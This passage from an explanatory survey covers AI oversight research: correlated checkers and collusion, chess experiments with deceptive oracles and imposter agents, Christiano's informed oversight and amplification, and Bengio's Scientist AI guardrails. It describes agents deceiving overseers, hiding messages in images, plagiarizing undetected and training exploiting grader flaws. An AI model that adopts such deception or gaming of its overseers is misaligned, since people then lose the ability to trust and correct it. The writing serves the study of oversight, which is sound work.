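Replacing one of the three similar checkers with an equally accurate but different one reduces the missed faults from about 501 to 53. Adding a hundred more checkers with the old blind spot would still leave at least 500. Testing each checker separately won't reveal the shared blind spot, since every checker in the table has the same 10% error rate. Developers have to give the checkers the same faults and count how often they fail together.

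Adding critics also produces more false alarms. If 20 critics each wrongly and independently object to 5% of sound plans, about 64% of sound plans will draw at least one objection. Drexler's rule that one dissenter can expose a deception therefore works best when people can dismiss a bad objection quickly.

Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far language models make the same mistakes. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are usually right, so the measure corrects for the agreement that their accuracy would produce by chance. In a simplified form for yes-or-no answers, it is

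similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two independent checkers that are each right 90% of the time agree in 82% of cases, because they are both right in 81% and both wrong in 1%. Their similarity is 0, compared with 1 for identical copies and about 0.47 for two checkers with the blind spot in the table. Goel and colleagues found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. If that trend continues, independent checkers will become harder to find as people come to depend on them more.

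Testing on known faults can uncover a blind spot, because a checker that makes honest mistakes will make them in the test too. Collusion is harder to measure, because three oracles could catch every planted fault and then let through a real one that serves their purposes. People could estimate the risk of collusion from a test only if the oracles couldn't tell the test from real work, as with Armstrong's spot checks.

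### Chess advice from an oracle that wants you to lose

Researchers can use chess to study untrustworthy advice without waiting for a superintelligent oracle, because chess programs already play far better than people. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (Miller, Yampolskiy, Armstrong et al., 2020) proposes giving a player one of two oracles at random. The friendly oracle's advice is meant to help the player win, and the anti-aligned oracle's advice is meant to make the player lose. The player knows the odds of getting each oracle but not which one they have. The odds are bad enough that the player does better ignoring all the advice than following all of it, so they can gain only by telling good advice from bad.

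Miller and colleagues would train four AI players together or in stages: the advised player, the two oracles and an opponent that doesn't know the oracles exist. The advised player would choose a move before hearing any advice, then keep it or switch to one an oracle suggests, which would show when the advice had changed its choice. They would mainly measure how likely it must be that an oracle is friendly before the player stops ignoring it. A threshold of 40% would be worse news for the use of powerful oracles than one of 20%.

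A low threshold can be misleading, however. Suppose a prize is behind one of ten doors, and only the oracle knows which. A random guess wins one time in ten, so the player should follow the oracle if it has more than a 10% chance of being friendly, even though the player can't judge its advice. The threshold is also low in chess when a player is about to lose anyway, so Miller and colleagues would track the player's estimated chance of winning and discount such cases.

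An anti-aligned oracle can't recommend obvious blunders, because the player would stop listening, so it has to find moves that look good but turn out badly later. A friendly oracle has a problem too, since the best move may look strange to a person, and a deceptive oracle can copy anything a friendly one says. Miller and colleagues also suggested giving the player advice from both kinds of oracle at once, with most of it from the anti-aligned one.

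People have since tried a version of this with human advisers. In the first game that *Deception Chess* describes, a human player faced the chess program Komodo 12 with help from one honest adviser and two deceptive ones. Someone else assigned the roles at random and told each adviser their role privately. The player could not rely on the majority, because two of the three advisers were deceptive. The player was also in a harder position than many overseers, because a chess player has to make some move, while engineers who distrust every plan for the electricity network can often leave it as it is.

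### A team that looks for its own imposter

*Agent Collectives Should Not Detect Their Own Imposters* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, May 2026) tested whether a group of AI agents should look for a deceiver among themselves or leave the search to an outsider. Four copies of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro played as a team against Stockfish, a chess program set to the level of a strong human player. On each turn the agents analysed four possible moves, discussed them and voted. In some games one agent was an imposter instructed to argue for a weak move, and the researchers used an evolutionary search to make its tactics more damaging and harder to detect.

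The outside overseer was a much smaller language model, with 3 billion parameters. Its advantage was that it had been trained on labelled examples of honest and deceptive agents. It read the discussion and estimated the probability that each agent was the imposter. In one version it reported these estimates to the team before the vote. In another it shared nothing with the agents and expelled any agent whose estimate was above 50%.

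Le Mercier and colleagues scored the final position of each game in centipawns (hundredths of a pawn), with positive scores favouring the team. The table gives the median of 20 games for each arrangement. A Gemini agent playing alone scored 0.

| Defence | No imposter | Strongest imposter |
|---|---|---|
| None | +198 | −284.5 |
| Agents warned that one of them may be an imposter | +46.5 | +145 |
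| Overseer reports its estimates to the agents | +93 | +30.5 |
| Overseer silently expels suspects | — | +262 |

The warning helped a lot when there was an imposter, but left the team about a pawn and a half worse off when there was none. Agents treated a possible imposter as a certain one. They accused one another, and some concluded that they were the imposter themselves. They also wrote 57% more reasoning text per turn.

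The overseer's reports caused a different problem. When it correctly said that nobody looked suspicious, agents understood this as intended in only 28% of cases. In another 29% they took it as evidence that their teammates were competent, and in 10% they read a probability of zero as a sign of guilt. In games with no imposter and no warning, honest agents who had backed the best move against the majority gave in 85% of the time after seeing such a report, compared with 31% without it. This matters for Drexler's scheme, which relies on honest dissenters.

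Against the strongest imposter, the warned team did better than the team that received the overseer's reports. The outside overseer did better than the warning only when it could act on its own judgement. It flagged the imposter in 34% of the imposter's turns, but one detection was enough to remove the imposter for the rest of the game. The overseer expelled the imposter in 89% of games, after an average of seven team decisions, and expelled only one honest agent across all 20 games.

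The comparison somewhat favours expulsion. In the other games a randomly chosen agent became the imposter on each turn, but in the expulsion games the same agent played the role throughout. Permanent removal is much less useful if the deceiver can be a different agent on the next turn. Le Mercier and colleagues also treat the +262 result as practically equivalent to the +198 of a team with no imposter, because the difference is small.

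When Le Mercier and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Pro, the same model the agents ran on, to read complete discussions and identify the imposters, it missed 61% of them. Its usual mistake was to treat an agent as honest if it argued for a plausible move in apparent good faith. A panel of Gemini judges would probably make the same mistake, so adding more of them might help very little.

A specialised overseer can also fail to keep up with new forms of deception. Le Mercier and colleagues measured this with the F1 score, which combines the share of imposters a detector catches with the share of its accusations that are correct; a perfect score is 1. A simple detector based on pairs of words scored 0.99 on the early imposters but 0.02 after they had evolved to evade it. The language-model overseer scored 0.616 on the evolved imposters. Adjusting it with ten deceptive and ten honest examples of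 a new tactic raised its score by 0.193 on average and improved it on 43 of 62 tactics. The researchers had these examples because they had planted the imposters, but someone overseeing a real group of agents would first have to discover which ones had lied.

The experiment used one model and one game. There was never more than one imposter at a time, so the imposter had no one to collude with, and the experiment did not test Drexler's main claim.

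## A stronger overseer that trains a weaker agent

In the chess experiment, the overseer watched agents that already existed. Paul Christiano, who developed much of this work as a researcher at OpenAI, wanted the overseer to shape an agent during training. In his scheme, the agent proposes an action, a smarter overseer scores it, and the training process adjusts the agent to earn higher scores.

The overseer scores an action partly by forecasting its results. Christiano thought this was unavoidable for long-term decisions, because no agent can learn by trial and error from results that take 40 years to arrive.

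Christiano pointed out that an overseer must know every relevant thing the agent knows to avoid being fooled, and that being smarter than the agent doesn't guarantee this. He called the difficulty of making sure the overseer knows enough the *informed oversight problem*. In one of his examples, people train an agent to paint original pictures, and it plagiarizes an obscure painting that the overseer has never seen. Even if the overseer knows far more about art than the agent, it will give the copy a high score.

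He later gave an example with higher stakes, an agent that defends a computer network. The overseer can see every bit that crosses the network but may not understand what the bits do. If the overseer gives high scores whenever there seems to have been no attack, the agent can earn them by making attacks harder to see.

### When a high score means a good answer

*Informed oversight*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, states the problem formally. An agent *A* produces an output *y*, and a stronger overseer *B* gives it a reward *B*(*y*). The output's true value to the overseer is *U*(*y*), which *B* may be unable to calculate.

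Training pushes *A* to maximise *B*(*y*), while the designers want it to maximise *U*(*y*). These come to the same thing if *B*(*y*) is an *efficient estimate* of *U*(*y*) relative to *A*, which roughly means that *A* can't predict the overseer's mistakes. One way to write the condition is

*E*<sub>A</sub>[*U*(*y*) − *B*(*y*)] = 0 for every output *y* that *A* could produce,

where *E*<sub>A</sub> is the average given everything *A* knows. The expected reward of each output then equals its expected value, so the output with the best expected reward is also the most valuable one, as far as *A* can tell.

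The condition allows the overseer to make large mistakes. Suppose *A* can produce an output worth 7 or one worth 5, and *B*'s scores are often wrong by 3 points in either direction. If *A* can't tell which way the errors will go, it expects rewards of 7 and 5 and chooses the better output. Now suppose *B* is always right, except that it overrates the worse output by 4 points, and *A* knows this. *A* then expects rewards of 7 and 9, so it chooses the worse output, even though *B* is more accurate overall.

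*A* can know such things because, while choosing *y*, it may have thoughts that *B* doesn't have. Training also gives the agent knowledge, since good reasoning about the world earns higher scores. Christiano accepted that an overseer could study the same data, but saw no guarantee that it would learn everything the agent had learned.

### A half-finished Sudoku

Arbital's first example is a Sudoku with many correct solutions. *A* fills in only part of the grid, and its output is valuable if those digits belong to some complete solution. *A* can find such digits by solving the whole puzzle and handing over part of the answer. *B* can solve the puzzle too, but it will probably find a different solution, which doesn't help it judge *A*'s digits.

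Checking that no digit repeats isn't enough. Take a Sudoku that uses the digits 1 to 4, with four 2×2 boxes. Suppose the top row begins 1, 2, and the second row has a 3 in its third square. Nothing repeats in any row, column or box. But the top row still needs a 3, and both its empty squares are in a box that already has one, so nobody can complete the grid.

In a grid with thousands of squares, *B* might not find a contradiction like this until it had filled in most of the other squares. *B* could try to complete the grid from *A*'s digits, but that is a new puzzle with fewer solutions and may be much harder than the original.

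If *B* can't tell a true partial solution from digits that merely avoid obvious clashes, it has to reward both equally. *A* then has no reason to do the extra work of solving the puzzle.

### A function that nobody can reverse

Another of Arbital's examples uses a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random, is thought to be one. In the example, *O* is the function, and an output *y* is valuable if it comes from an input beginning with 111, so that *y* = *O*(111*x*) for some *x*. *A* chooses an *x*, computes *O*(111*x*) and outputs the result.

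To check the string without help, *B* would have to find a suitable *x*. If *x* has 125 bits, there are 2<sup>125</sup> possibilities, or about 4 × 10<sup>37</sup>. At a billion billion guesses a second, trying them all would take more than a trillion years. If *O* is one-way, a much more intelligent *B* would have the same trouble.

Both examples have an easy remedy, however. *A* can give *B* the completed Sudoku or *x*, and *B* can check either one quickly. *B* only has to announce that it won't reward answers without this evidence.

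### When the only proof is a proof of guilt

The remedy fails if the goal is reversed. Suppose the valuable strings are those that do *not* equal *O*(111*x*) for any short *x*. *A* is supposed to pick 256 bits at random. If short means 125 bits, the chance of picking a forbidden string by accident is less than 1 in 10<sup>39</sup>. But *A* could choose an *x* and output the forbidden string *O*(111*x*), and *B* couldn't distinguish it from a random string.

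If *A* cheated, it could prove this by revealing *x*, though it would lose its reward, but if it was honest, it has no short proof that no such *x* exists. Arbital gives a more familiar version, in which the agent must produce pictures of cats that contain no secret messages. An agent could hide a message by spreading it invisibly through the colours of the pixels, and could prove it had done so by showing how to read the message, but an agent that hid nothing has no similar way to prove that.

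A comment on the Arbital page explains the distinction. In the original Sudoku and one-way function examples, the agent can justify a good answer, and it is easy to give the agent a reason to do so. In the reversed example and the cat pictures, a short proof exists only when the answer is bad, so the overseer has to get the agent to produce evidence against its own work. The comment adds that realistic cases will have many arguments on both sides.

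Most safety questions are like the cat pictures example. An engineer who asks whether a plan for the electricity network contains a deliberate weakness faces the same problem as in the lost earring example.

Arbital discusses making *A* prove that it chose its string at random. For instance, *A* could commit to a string, and *B* could then combine it with random bits of its own. This helps with random strings, but it doesn't extend well to problems where the answer shouldn't be random, such as planning an electricity network.

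### Refusing whatever the overseer can't follow

If the overseer gives a low score to anything it doesn't understand, people permanently give up a large range of things the AI could do, and less careful developers will overtake them. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, Christiano imagines an AI that recommends a design for a particle accelerator and gives an argument about physics that people can't understand. They can approve the design and see whether it works, or refuse it, as this overseer would.

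He also doubted that an overseer could draw a line between actions it understands and actions it doesn't. Any real action has many consequences, and the overseer will understand some of them and miss others.

Asking the agent to explain itself doesn't fully solve the problem either. In one discussion, a participant described an agent that searches for plans that serve a harmful aim but also have a normal, convincing explanation, which would lead the overseer to approve them. A critic replied that further training should remove this agent, since an agent that cared only about approval would score slightly higher. That is true if training finds the highest-scoring agent, but it often doesn't.

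### Paying the agent to confess

Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding explanations directly. The agent's reward would be the overseer's score for the action, plus a bonus for how much the overseer learned from the explanation. But since the agent chooses both the action and the explanation, a large bonus may lead it to choose actions because there is a lot to explain about them, whether or not they are good. And if an explanation would lower the overseer's score by more than the bonus, the agent earns more reward by withholding it.

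Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, tried to fix this by having the overseer score the action before it reads the explanation. The overseer remembers all earlier explanations and gives the bonus only for information it didn't already have.

Suppose the overseer thinks an original painting is worth 6 and a copied one is worth 9. If it learns how the copying was done, it will value such copies at only 2. The first explanation of the copying earns a bonus of 3.

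| What the agent does | Score plus bonus | Saunders's reward, first time | Saunders's reward, once the overseer has learned the trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paints an original | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Copies and says nothing | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| Copies and explains | 2 + 3 = 5 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 2 + 0 = 2 |

The agent does best under the simple scheme by copying and saying nothing, whereas under Saunders's scheme its best strategy is to copy and then disclose it, after which copying no longer benefits the agent. The agent has no reason to withhold information for later, because each action is a separate episode, as in Armstrong's oracle designs.

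The repair works only if each confession teaches the overseer something general. Admitting to copying a particular painting would help the overseer recognise that painting, while explaining how the agent finds obscure works to copy might help it catch many later copies. Saunders concedes that the agent would be harder to train, because it earns the bonus for each kind of explanation only once. An agent may also learn to use a trick well before it learns to explain it, and nobody could detect the trick in the meantime, so the scheme doesn't help at all if the agent can never explain the trick in a general way.

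The agent also has to carry out a bad action at least once to be rewarded for explaining it. That does little harm when the action is copying a painting, but engineers could hardly allow it for a plan that might cut off a country's electricity.

In *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*, Saunders proposed raising the penalty for a forbidden action as the chance of detecting it falls. Suppose cheating gains the agent 5 points and the overseer catches it one time in 1,000. With any penalty above 5,000 points, the agent would lose points on average by cheating.

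The overseer needs a way to catch the agent occasionally. Saunders assumes a known set of possible hints, at least one of which would expose what the agent is hiding, so that an overseer with a random hint sometimes succeeds. In the reversed one-way function, the hints are the possible values of *x*. A random guess would succeed about once in 4 × 10<sup>37</sup> attempts, so the penalty would have to exceed 2 × 10<sup>38</sup> points. The overseer would never impose this penalty during training, so only its understanding of the rule could deter the agent from cheating. Saunders assumes the agent has this understanding. He leaves open how to estimate the chance of detection and how to find a suitable set of hints in general.

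### Looking at how the agent reached its answer

An overseer that could see the agent's reasoning wouldn't need a confession. In the one-way function example, it would see the agent choose *x*. According to Arbital, the drawback is that the overseer has to understand something about how the agent's mind works, and a solution that makes only weak assumptions about that mind would be better.

How hard this is depends on where the agent keeps its knowledge. If the agent looks up paintings in an external memory, the overseer can check which ones it looked at. If training has stored details of those paintings in the agent's weights, there may be no such record, and the overseer needs tools that can read a model's internals. Researchers have since begun to build and test such tools.

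Christiano's standard is easier to meet than a complete understanding of the agent. The overseer has to know what facts the agent knows, but can ignore the rest of the agent's workings. He gave the example of linear regression, a method that fits a straight line to data. A person who looks at the fitted line probably knows everything the method found, although fitting the line by hand would have taken much longer.

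### Amplification

Christiano's own proposal was to build the overseer out of the agent. *Amplification* starts with a model that can answer fairly simple questions. It then repeats three steps:

1. A person receives a harder question, splits it into smaller ones, gives those to several copies of the model and combines the answers.
2. Developers train a new model to answer as well as this team does, either by imitating the team or by earning high scores from it.
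3. Copies of the new model replace the old ones in the team, which can now handle harder questions.

To judge the electricity plan, the person might ask one copy which power lines carry the most current at the busiest hour, another what happens if the largest power station fails, and a third whether the plan's figures add up. After many rounds, models might also take over the person's job of splitting the questions.

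In each round, the team is supposed to be smarter than the model it trains, because it consists of several copies of that model's predecessor and has more time to think. Repeated training reduces the number of model calls needed. If every question is split into ten parts, through six levels, a single answer could require a million simple answers. A newly trained model does the work of a whole level by itself, so the team needs to call it only about ten times.

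An overseer that uses ten copies of the agent still takes about ten times as much compute to run as the agent alone. Christiano considered this acceptable if the overseer scored fewer than one in ten of the agent's actions, but it isn't clear that an agent can learn well from so few scores.

For informed oversight, the team must also have all the information the new model has. Christiano wanted a question-answering system with *ascription universality*, which means that it is better informed than any particular simpler computation. Suppose a team with this property rewards an agent, and the agent chooses one action over another because it expects a higher reward. If the agent is right about the reward, the team believes the chosen action is better. People should trust the team over the agent on every point, so they should believe this too.

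The argument depends on whether a large enough team can follow any reasoning that works. Some reliable reasoning may not break down into small, understandable pieces. An experienced doctor may recognise a rare disease at a glance but be unable to say how, and a model trained on millions of cases could have many such abilities. A team that splits up the question might never reproduce what the model had learned.

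In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky made the broader complaint that Christiano would deal with one difficulty in a way that seemed to make another worse. Yudkowsky could not see a single concrete version of the scheme in which all the parts worked at once.

Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI ran the first experiments in 2018, on small algorithmic tasks such as finding the shortest path through a network. A hand-written program split up the questions in place of a person. The model learned the tasks without being given answers to the hard questions. In 2021, Christiano and another group of OpenAI researchers used a similar method to summarise whole books. The model summarised short passages and then summarised the summaries, so people could judge each step without reading the book. Its summaries were as good as human ones for about 5% of the books.

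These experiments showed that splitting a task can produce a useful training signal. They provide little evidence about informed oversight, because neither tested whether the overseer could discover information the model had an incentive to hide. In December 2022, Christiano was still considering AI supervisors that score a planning AI, in a published discussion with Gabriel Alfour of the AI safety company Conjecture.

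### Training finds the blind spots

A critic of Christiano's scheme pointed out that training can exploit the overseer even if the agent doesn't intend to mislead it. The agent might be thinking about an unrelated subject in a way that happens to trigger a flaw in the overseer's judgement. It would then get a high score, so training would encourage it to think that way more often. The overseer could not detect this problem by searching the agent's thoughts for a plan to deceive it.

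Suppose one output in 1,000 triggers a flaw that makes the overseer give the highest possible score. An agent that submits a random output has a 0.1% chance of exploiting the flaw. If it generates 1,000 outputs and submits the one with the highest score, the chance rises to about 63%, and with 10,000 it is more than 99.99%. Training is a more complicated search, but it also favours whatever scores best. An overseer that is right 99.9% of the time can therefore end up approving mostly bad work.

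*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) rates a range of alignment proposals by how able and motivated the main AI would be to exploit the AI systems that help train it. The ratings are subjective, but many proposals are rated high-risk and none risk-free. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises the same concern about AI agents that do safety research. Optimisation will concentrate their mistakes where human reviewers are least likely to catch them, and the mistakes may not look like ones a person would make.

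One way to limit the search is to keep the trained agent close to a model that merely imitates the team. Yudkowsky has argued that an exact imitation of a person would be as trustworthy as that person, which isn't true of a system trained to win the person's approval. Christiano thought such limits might help, but developers would have to fix the overseer's flaws anyway, because an AI that couldn't search through many actions for the one with the highest score would fall behind one that could. Amplified teams also search for good answers, so they could run into the same flaws without any training. The critic thought a search by the team would be safer, since the team understands the situation and can decide how many options to examine, while a training process follows rules its designers fixed in advance.

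Christiano mostly hoped to solve the problem with *security amplification*, which tries to make harmful inputs harder to find with each round. If each round made them 1,000 times harder to find, five rounds would make them 10<sup>15</sup> times harder, and in practice nobody would come across one. In *universality and security amplification*, he describes a way for a team to answer a question without any member considering anything as complex as the question. A long, manipulative message might persuade a person who read all of it, but each team member would see only a small, harmless-looking piece.

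One commenter objected that a team working this way can carry out any computation a computer can, so its members could together run a harmful program without any of them being corrupted or noticing what it did. Christiano later wrote that the method can't work by itself, although he still found the basic approach plausible. He also accepted that security amplification would remove only weaknesses that came from the person, and that training could introduce new ones.

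Another researcher, who was more doubtful than Christiano about training with rewards, suggested inspecting the agent throughout training. Developers would save a copy at each stage, and the amplified team would find the copy where a problem first appeared and retrain from the one before it. This works only if training is slow and gradual enough for the team to recognise each problem as it develops. The critic replied that a simple training process with a huge amount of computing power might eventually find every flaw in the overseer, and that future training methods might improve in sudden jumps. When the critic asked how the team could be sure of catching every attack, the researcher called that the hard part and a very open question.

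The objection also affects what an overseer needs to know. *nuances with ascription universality* suggests that a definition of a well-informed overseer should cover the beliefs of any system that helped create the agent, as well as the agent's own. If a training process has in effect discovered that a phrase wins approval, the agent may use the phrase without knowing why it works, and an overseer that knew only what the agent knew would miss the reason too.

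Alex Turner, who also criticised the oracle designs, considers any scheme doomed if it trains an AI to produce plans a grader will rate highly, because he doubts anyone can build a grader without exploitable flaws. He thinks other approaches to alignment could avoid this problem.

### The same goal in 2025

Google DeepMind's 2025 safety plan, by Shah and colleagues, keeps Christiano's goal under the name *amplified oversight*. The aim is for people to judge an AI's output about as well as they would if they fully understood why the AI had produced it. The plan relies heavily on AI critics, like the one that finds flaws in a long contract. If the critic is a copy of the agent, it starts with the same knowledge, which removes one of the overseer's disadvantages in the plagiarism example. But the critic also needs an incentive to reveal that knowledge, and people must be able to follow its criticism.

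The plan leaves open how to confirm that an overseer has reached this standard. If a team misses something the agent knows, the agent's answer will still look good to them, as the copied painting did to the art expert.

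## Scientist AI as a guardrail

Christiano's overseer trains the agent, so the agent could learn to exploit the overseer's mistakes. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher, wants to use an overseer as a *guardrail* instead, a check that can block an action before it takes effect. His overseer would be a *Scientist AI*, a system that estimates how likely things are and has no goals of its own. When an agent proposes an action, the Scientist AI would estimate the probability of harm, and ordinary software would block the action if the risk was too high.

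Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, in June 2025 to build this system. Earlier that year, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* set out the general proposal, in which the guardrail could monitor narrow AI systems, powerful agents or another copy of itself. The mathematical work started with the more basic problem of how cautious a guardrail must be when the true theory of the world is unknown.

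### A bound on the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, imagine a committee whose members each have a different theory of the world. The theories fit the evidence equally well and one of them is correct, but nobody knows which. Suppose nine members think a plan for the electricity network has a 0.1% chance of causing a blackout, and the tenth thinks the chance is 50%. The average estimate is about 5%, which understates the danger tenfold if the tenth member is right. The highest estimate can never be too low, because one member's estimate is correct.

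A real predictor would have theories of unequal plausibility. In Bayesian statistics, each theory τ starts with a *prior* probability, and the data *D* turn this into a *posterior* probability:

*P*(τ | *D*) ∝ *P*(τ) × *P*(*D* | τ)

A theory gains weight if it made the data likely. The guardrail has to ignore theories that the data have almost ruled out, or it would block every action because some far-fetched theory would predict that the action would cause harm.

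The paper's main result gives a rule for which theories the guardrail can ignore. Rank the theories from most to least plausible, and keep a theory if it has at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and everything ranked above it. Let *K* be the set of theories kept, and δ the risk people accept that the guarantee will fail. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

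*P*(harm | *x*, τ<sub>true</sub>, *D*) ≤ the highest value of *P*(harm | *x*, τ, *D*) for any τ in *K*

for every proposed action *x*, at every time. The true chance of harm is therefore no higher than the estimate of the most worried theory in the set.

This requires a lot of caution. If the true theory had a prior of 1% and people accepted a 5% risk of failure, α would have to be below 0.0005, so the guardrail would have to consider theories with as little as one two-thousandth of the weight.

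Bengio and colleagues also prove a simpler bound for data that are independent samples from a fixed process. Given enough data, the guardrail can consult a single theory, the one with the largest product of posterior probability and predicted chance of harm. They don't say how much data is enough, and they call the assumption of independent data unrealistic, since an agent's actions change what it observes next.

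Both bounds assume that the true theory is on the list, with a prior above zero. Otherwise, the predictor may never settle on one theory. In the paper's example, a coin is fair, but the predictor considers only two theories, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it lands heads 30% of the time. As the tosses continue, the predictor becomes almost certain of one theory, then of the other, again and again.

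The bound can help against agents that tamper with evidence. Suppose an agent could disable the alarms that record blackouts. "A blackout happened" and "the alarms recorded a blackout" make the same predictions as long as the alarms work, so no amount of past data can separate them. With a small enough α, the guardrail keeps both theories. If the true theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can then block the first attempt, before it has seen any example of tampering.

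### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds on a *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses which arm of a gambling machine to pull. Their machine had ten arms, each with a known list of ten yes/no features. A hidden list determined which features paid out, so there were 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible theories, all equally likely at the start. An arm's average payout was the number of its features that paid, and each pull added random noise.

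The agent favoured arms it expected to give high rewards. But if a single reward went above a limit, the machine exploded and the episode ended. The researchers set the limit at about the best arm's expected reward, so that seeking reward was dangerous, as seeking profit can be. Each episode lasted up to 25 pulls, and they ran 10,000 episodes for each setting.

Each guardrail blocked any arm whose estimated chance of an explosion was above a chosen level. The results for the main bound depended heavily on α:

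| Guardrail | What happened |
|---|---|
| Main bound, α close to 0 | Blocked almost every arm, so there were few explosions and little reward |
| Main bound, middling α | Similar to averaging over the theories, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Main bound, α close to 1 | Rarely blocked anything, and explosions were frequent |
| Average over all theories | No explosions at strict levels, frequent explosions at loose ones |
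| Knows the true theory | Almost no explosions at strict levels, many when it allowed a 10% risk per pull |

The last row shows that knowing the truth doesn't make a loose limit safe. If every pull has a 10% chance of an explosion, the chance of at least one explosion in 25 pulls is 1 − 0.9<sup>25</sup>, or about 93%.

The guarantee was also weak at settings that gave the agent much freedom to act. Every theory began with a prior of 1/1,024, so a 95% guarantee requires α below about 0.00005, and the proof guarantees nothing when α is above 1/1,024. At large values of α, the guardrail usually underestimated the danger of arms that had a 50% chance of exploding.

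This was also an easy case, because a computer can check all 1,024 theories. The paper lists six open problems for more realistic cases. They include estimating posteriors over far more theories than anyone could list, finding the cautious theory quickly enough to block an action, and limiting how often the guardrail blocks harmless actions. Another is that the agent might learn to find loopholes in a neural network's estimates of risk, which is how training defeated Christiano's overseer.

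### Someone claimed it, or it is true

The 2024 paper assumes a predictor that reports its posterior honestly. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), Bengio, Richardson and colleagues describe how to train one. They think today's language models can acquire goals in two ways. The models learn to imitate text written by people, who want things such as staying alive. Developers then reward the models for answers that people approve of, which can teach flattery or worse.

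The first step is therefore to rewrite the training data. Direct measurements, the outputs of computer programs and proven statements go in as facts. Nearly everything else goes in as a record that someone said something, with the source and date. In one of the paper's examples, the Flat Earth Society states in 2025 that the Earth is constantly accelerating upward. The training data includes only the fact that the society stated this. Whether the statement is true is a separate question with its own probability.

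If most of the data are records of what people said, the predictor might learn only to forecast what people say. To prevent this, the design adds an *Explainer*, a trained component that suggests possible explanations for each record. When someone makes a claim, the Explainer must include the possibility that the claim is true. For example, if an engineer writes that a transformer is sound, one explanation is that it is sound, and another is that the engineer wants to avoid an inspection. The predictor gives each explanation a probability, and training adjusts these probabilities according to how well the explanations account for all the data.

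Bengio and colleagues assume that facts will usually explain the records better than motives do. A sound transformer would explain the engineer's note, the temperature logs and the lack of faults all at once, whereas an explanation that gave each record a separate motive would be much longer. This assumption is plausible where there are plenty of measurements, but less so for questions on which many people repeat the same belief and hardly anyone has checked it, because the records might look the same whether or not the belief was true.

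If the separation works, a Scientist AI would avoid a limitation of the counterfactual oracle, which could forecast an expert panel's verdict but would repeat the panel's mistakes. People could ask a Scientist AI both whether the electricity plan will cause blackouts and whether experts would say it will, and the two answers could differ.

### A predictor with no stake in its answers

The second step sets the target for training. Let *Q* be the predictor and *P*<sub>n</sub> the Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset of *n* records. The training objective *J*(*Q*) must be zero when *Q* gives the same probabilities as *P*<sub>n</sub> and positive otherwise. Nobody can calculate this posterior exactly, so a real predictor would only approximate it.

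The paper calls such a predictor honest because its answers depend on the prior, the data and the model, and never on their consequences. An honest predictor can still be wrong. For a hard question, the Explainer can generate several sets of intermediate statements, and the predictor can estimate the probability of each statement and average the results. People can then inspect the chain of reasoning.

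The third step is *consequence-invariant training*, in which no part of training may reward, penalise or select a predictor because of what happens when people use its answers. This rules out reinforcement learning on real-world outcomes. It also rules out releasing several versions of the predictor and keeping the one whose forecasts turned out best, since that version might have done best by making its forecasts come true.

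The guardrail depends on answers to questions about consequences, and the predictor can still learn to give them, but everything it learns has to come from the fixed dataset. Developers can add later events as ordinary records to the data for a future training run.

Bengio and colleagues define consequence invariance formally using symmetries. Suppose a marker moves left or right along a line, the published forecast influences its direction, and left and right are mirror images in all the predictor's information. A consequence-invariant predictor's forecasts must then have the same symmetry. If they push the marker towards +5 from some position on the right, they must push it equally hard towards −5 from the matching position on the left. At 0, they can't push it either way. The forecasts therefore can't steer the marker to +5 from everywhere on the line.

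It could still steer the marker to 0, because 0 is its own mirror image. The protection covers only outcomes with a distinct mirror image, and the paper doesn't analyse how many harmful outcomes have one. A predictor with ordinary, lopsided errors will also break the symmetry, so the paper requires symmetry only of the training process and the objective.

### When the guardrail blocks an output

People first choose an event *H* that they want to prevent, such as a national blackout, and describe it in ordinary language. The predictor then estimates the probability of *H* twice, once if the system releases an output and once if it withholds the output. The guardrail compares the two on the scale of *log-odds*, where a probability *p* becomes ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). The excess is

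ln(*p*<sub>release</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>release</sub>)) − ln(*p*<sub>withhold</sub> / (1 − *p*<sub>withhold</sub>))

and counts as zero if it is negative. The guardrail blocks the output if the excess reaches a threshold.

Suppose the chance of a blackout is 0.1% if the system abstains and 1% if it acts. The log-odds are about −6.9 and −4.6, so the excess is about 2.3. The guardrail would block the action at a threshold of 2 but allow it at a threshold of 3.

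| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 2.31 |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 2.30 |
| 10% | 50% | 2.20 |
| 1% | 0.1% | 0 |

A threshold of 2.25 would block an action that raises the risk from one in a million to one in 100,000, but allow one that raises it from 10% to 50%. On this scale, a tiny increase in the risk of a rare disaster can count for more than a large increase in the risk of harm that is already fairly likely, so designers who used it would probably also want a limit on the total risk.

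The rule also assumes that withholding an output is safe. That is reasonable if the engineers can leave the electricity network as it is, but not if a storm is coming and every option is risky. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need a separate analysis, and that a guardrail on an agent's actions needs a cautious default action to fall back on. Questions with impossible premises are another problem, because a probability conditional on an impossible event is undefined. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes rejecting these questions as unsafe.

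Small risks can add up without any single output reaching the threshold. If 50 outputs each raised the log-odds of harm by 0.1 and the increases added together, its probability would rise from 0.1% to about 13%. The paper therefore sets a second limit, on the excess risk from the whole deployment. It leaves open how to divide that limit among individual outputs.

### Why dangerous predictors should be rare

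Training could still produce a predictor that hides risks. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if using it, with its guardrail in place, raises the log-odds of *H* by more than the limit for the whole deployment. Their theorem says that at every step *t* of training,

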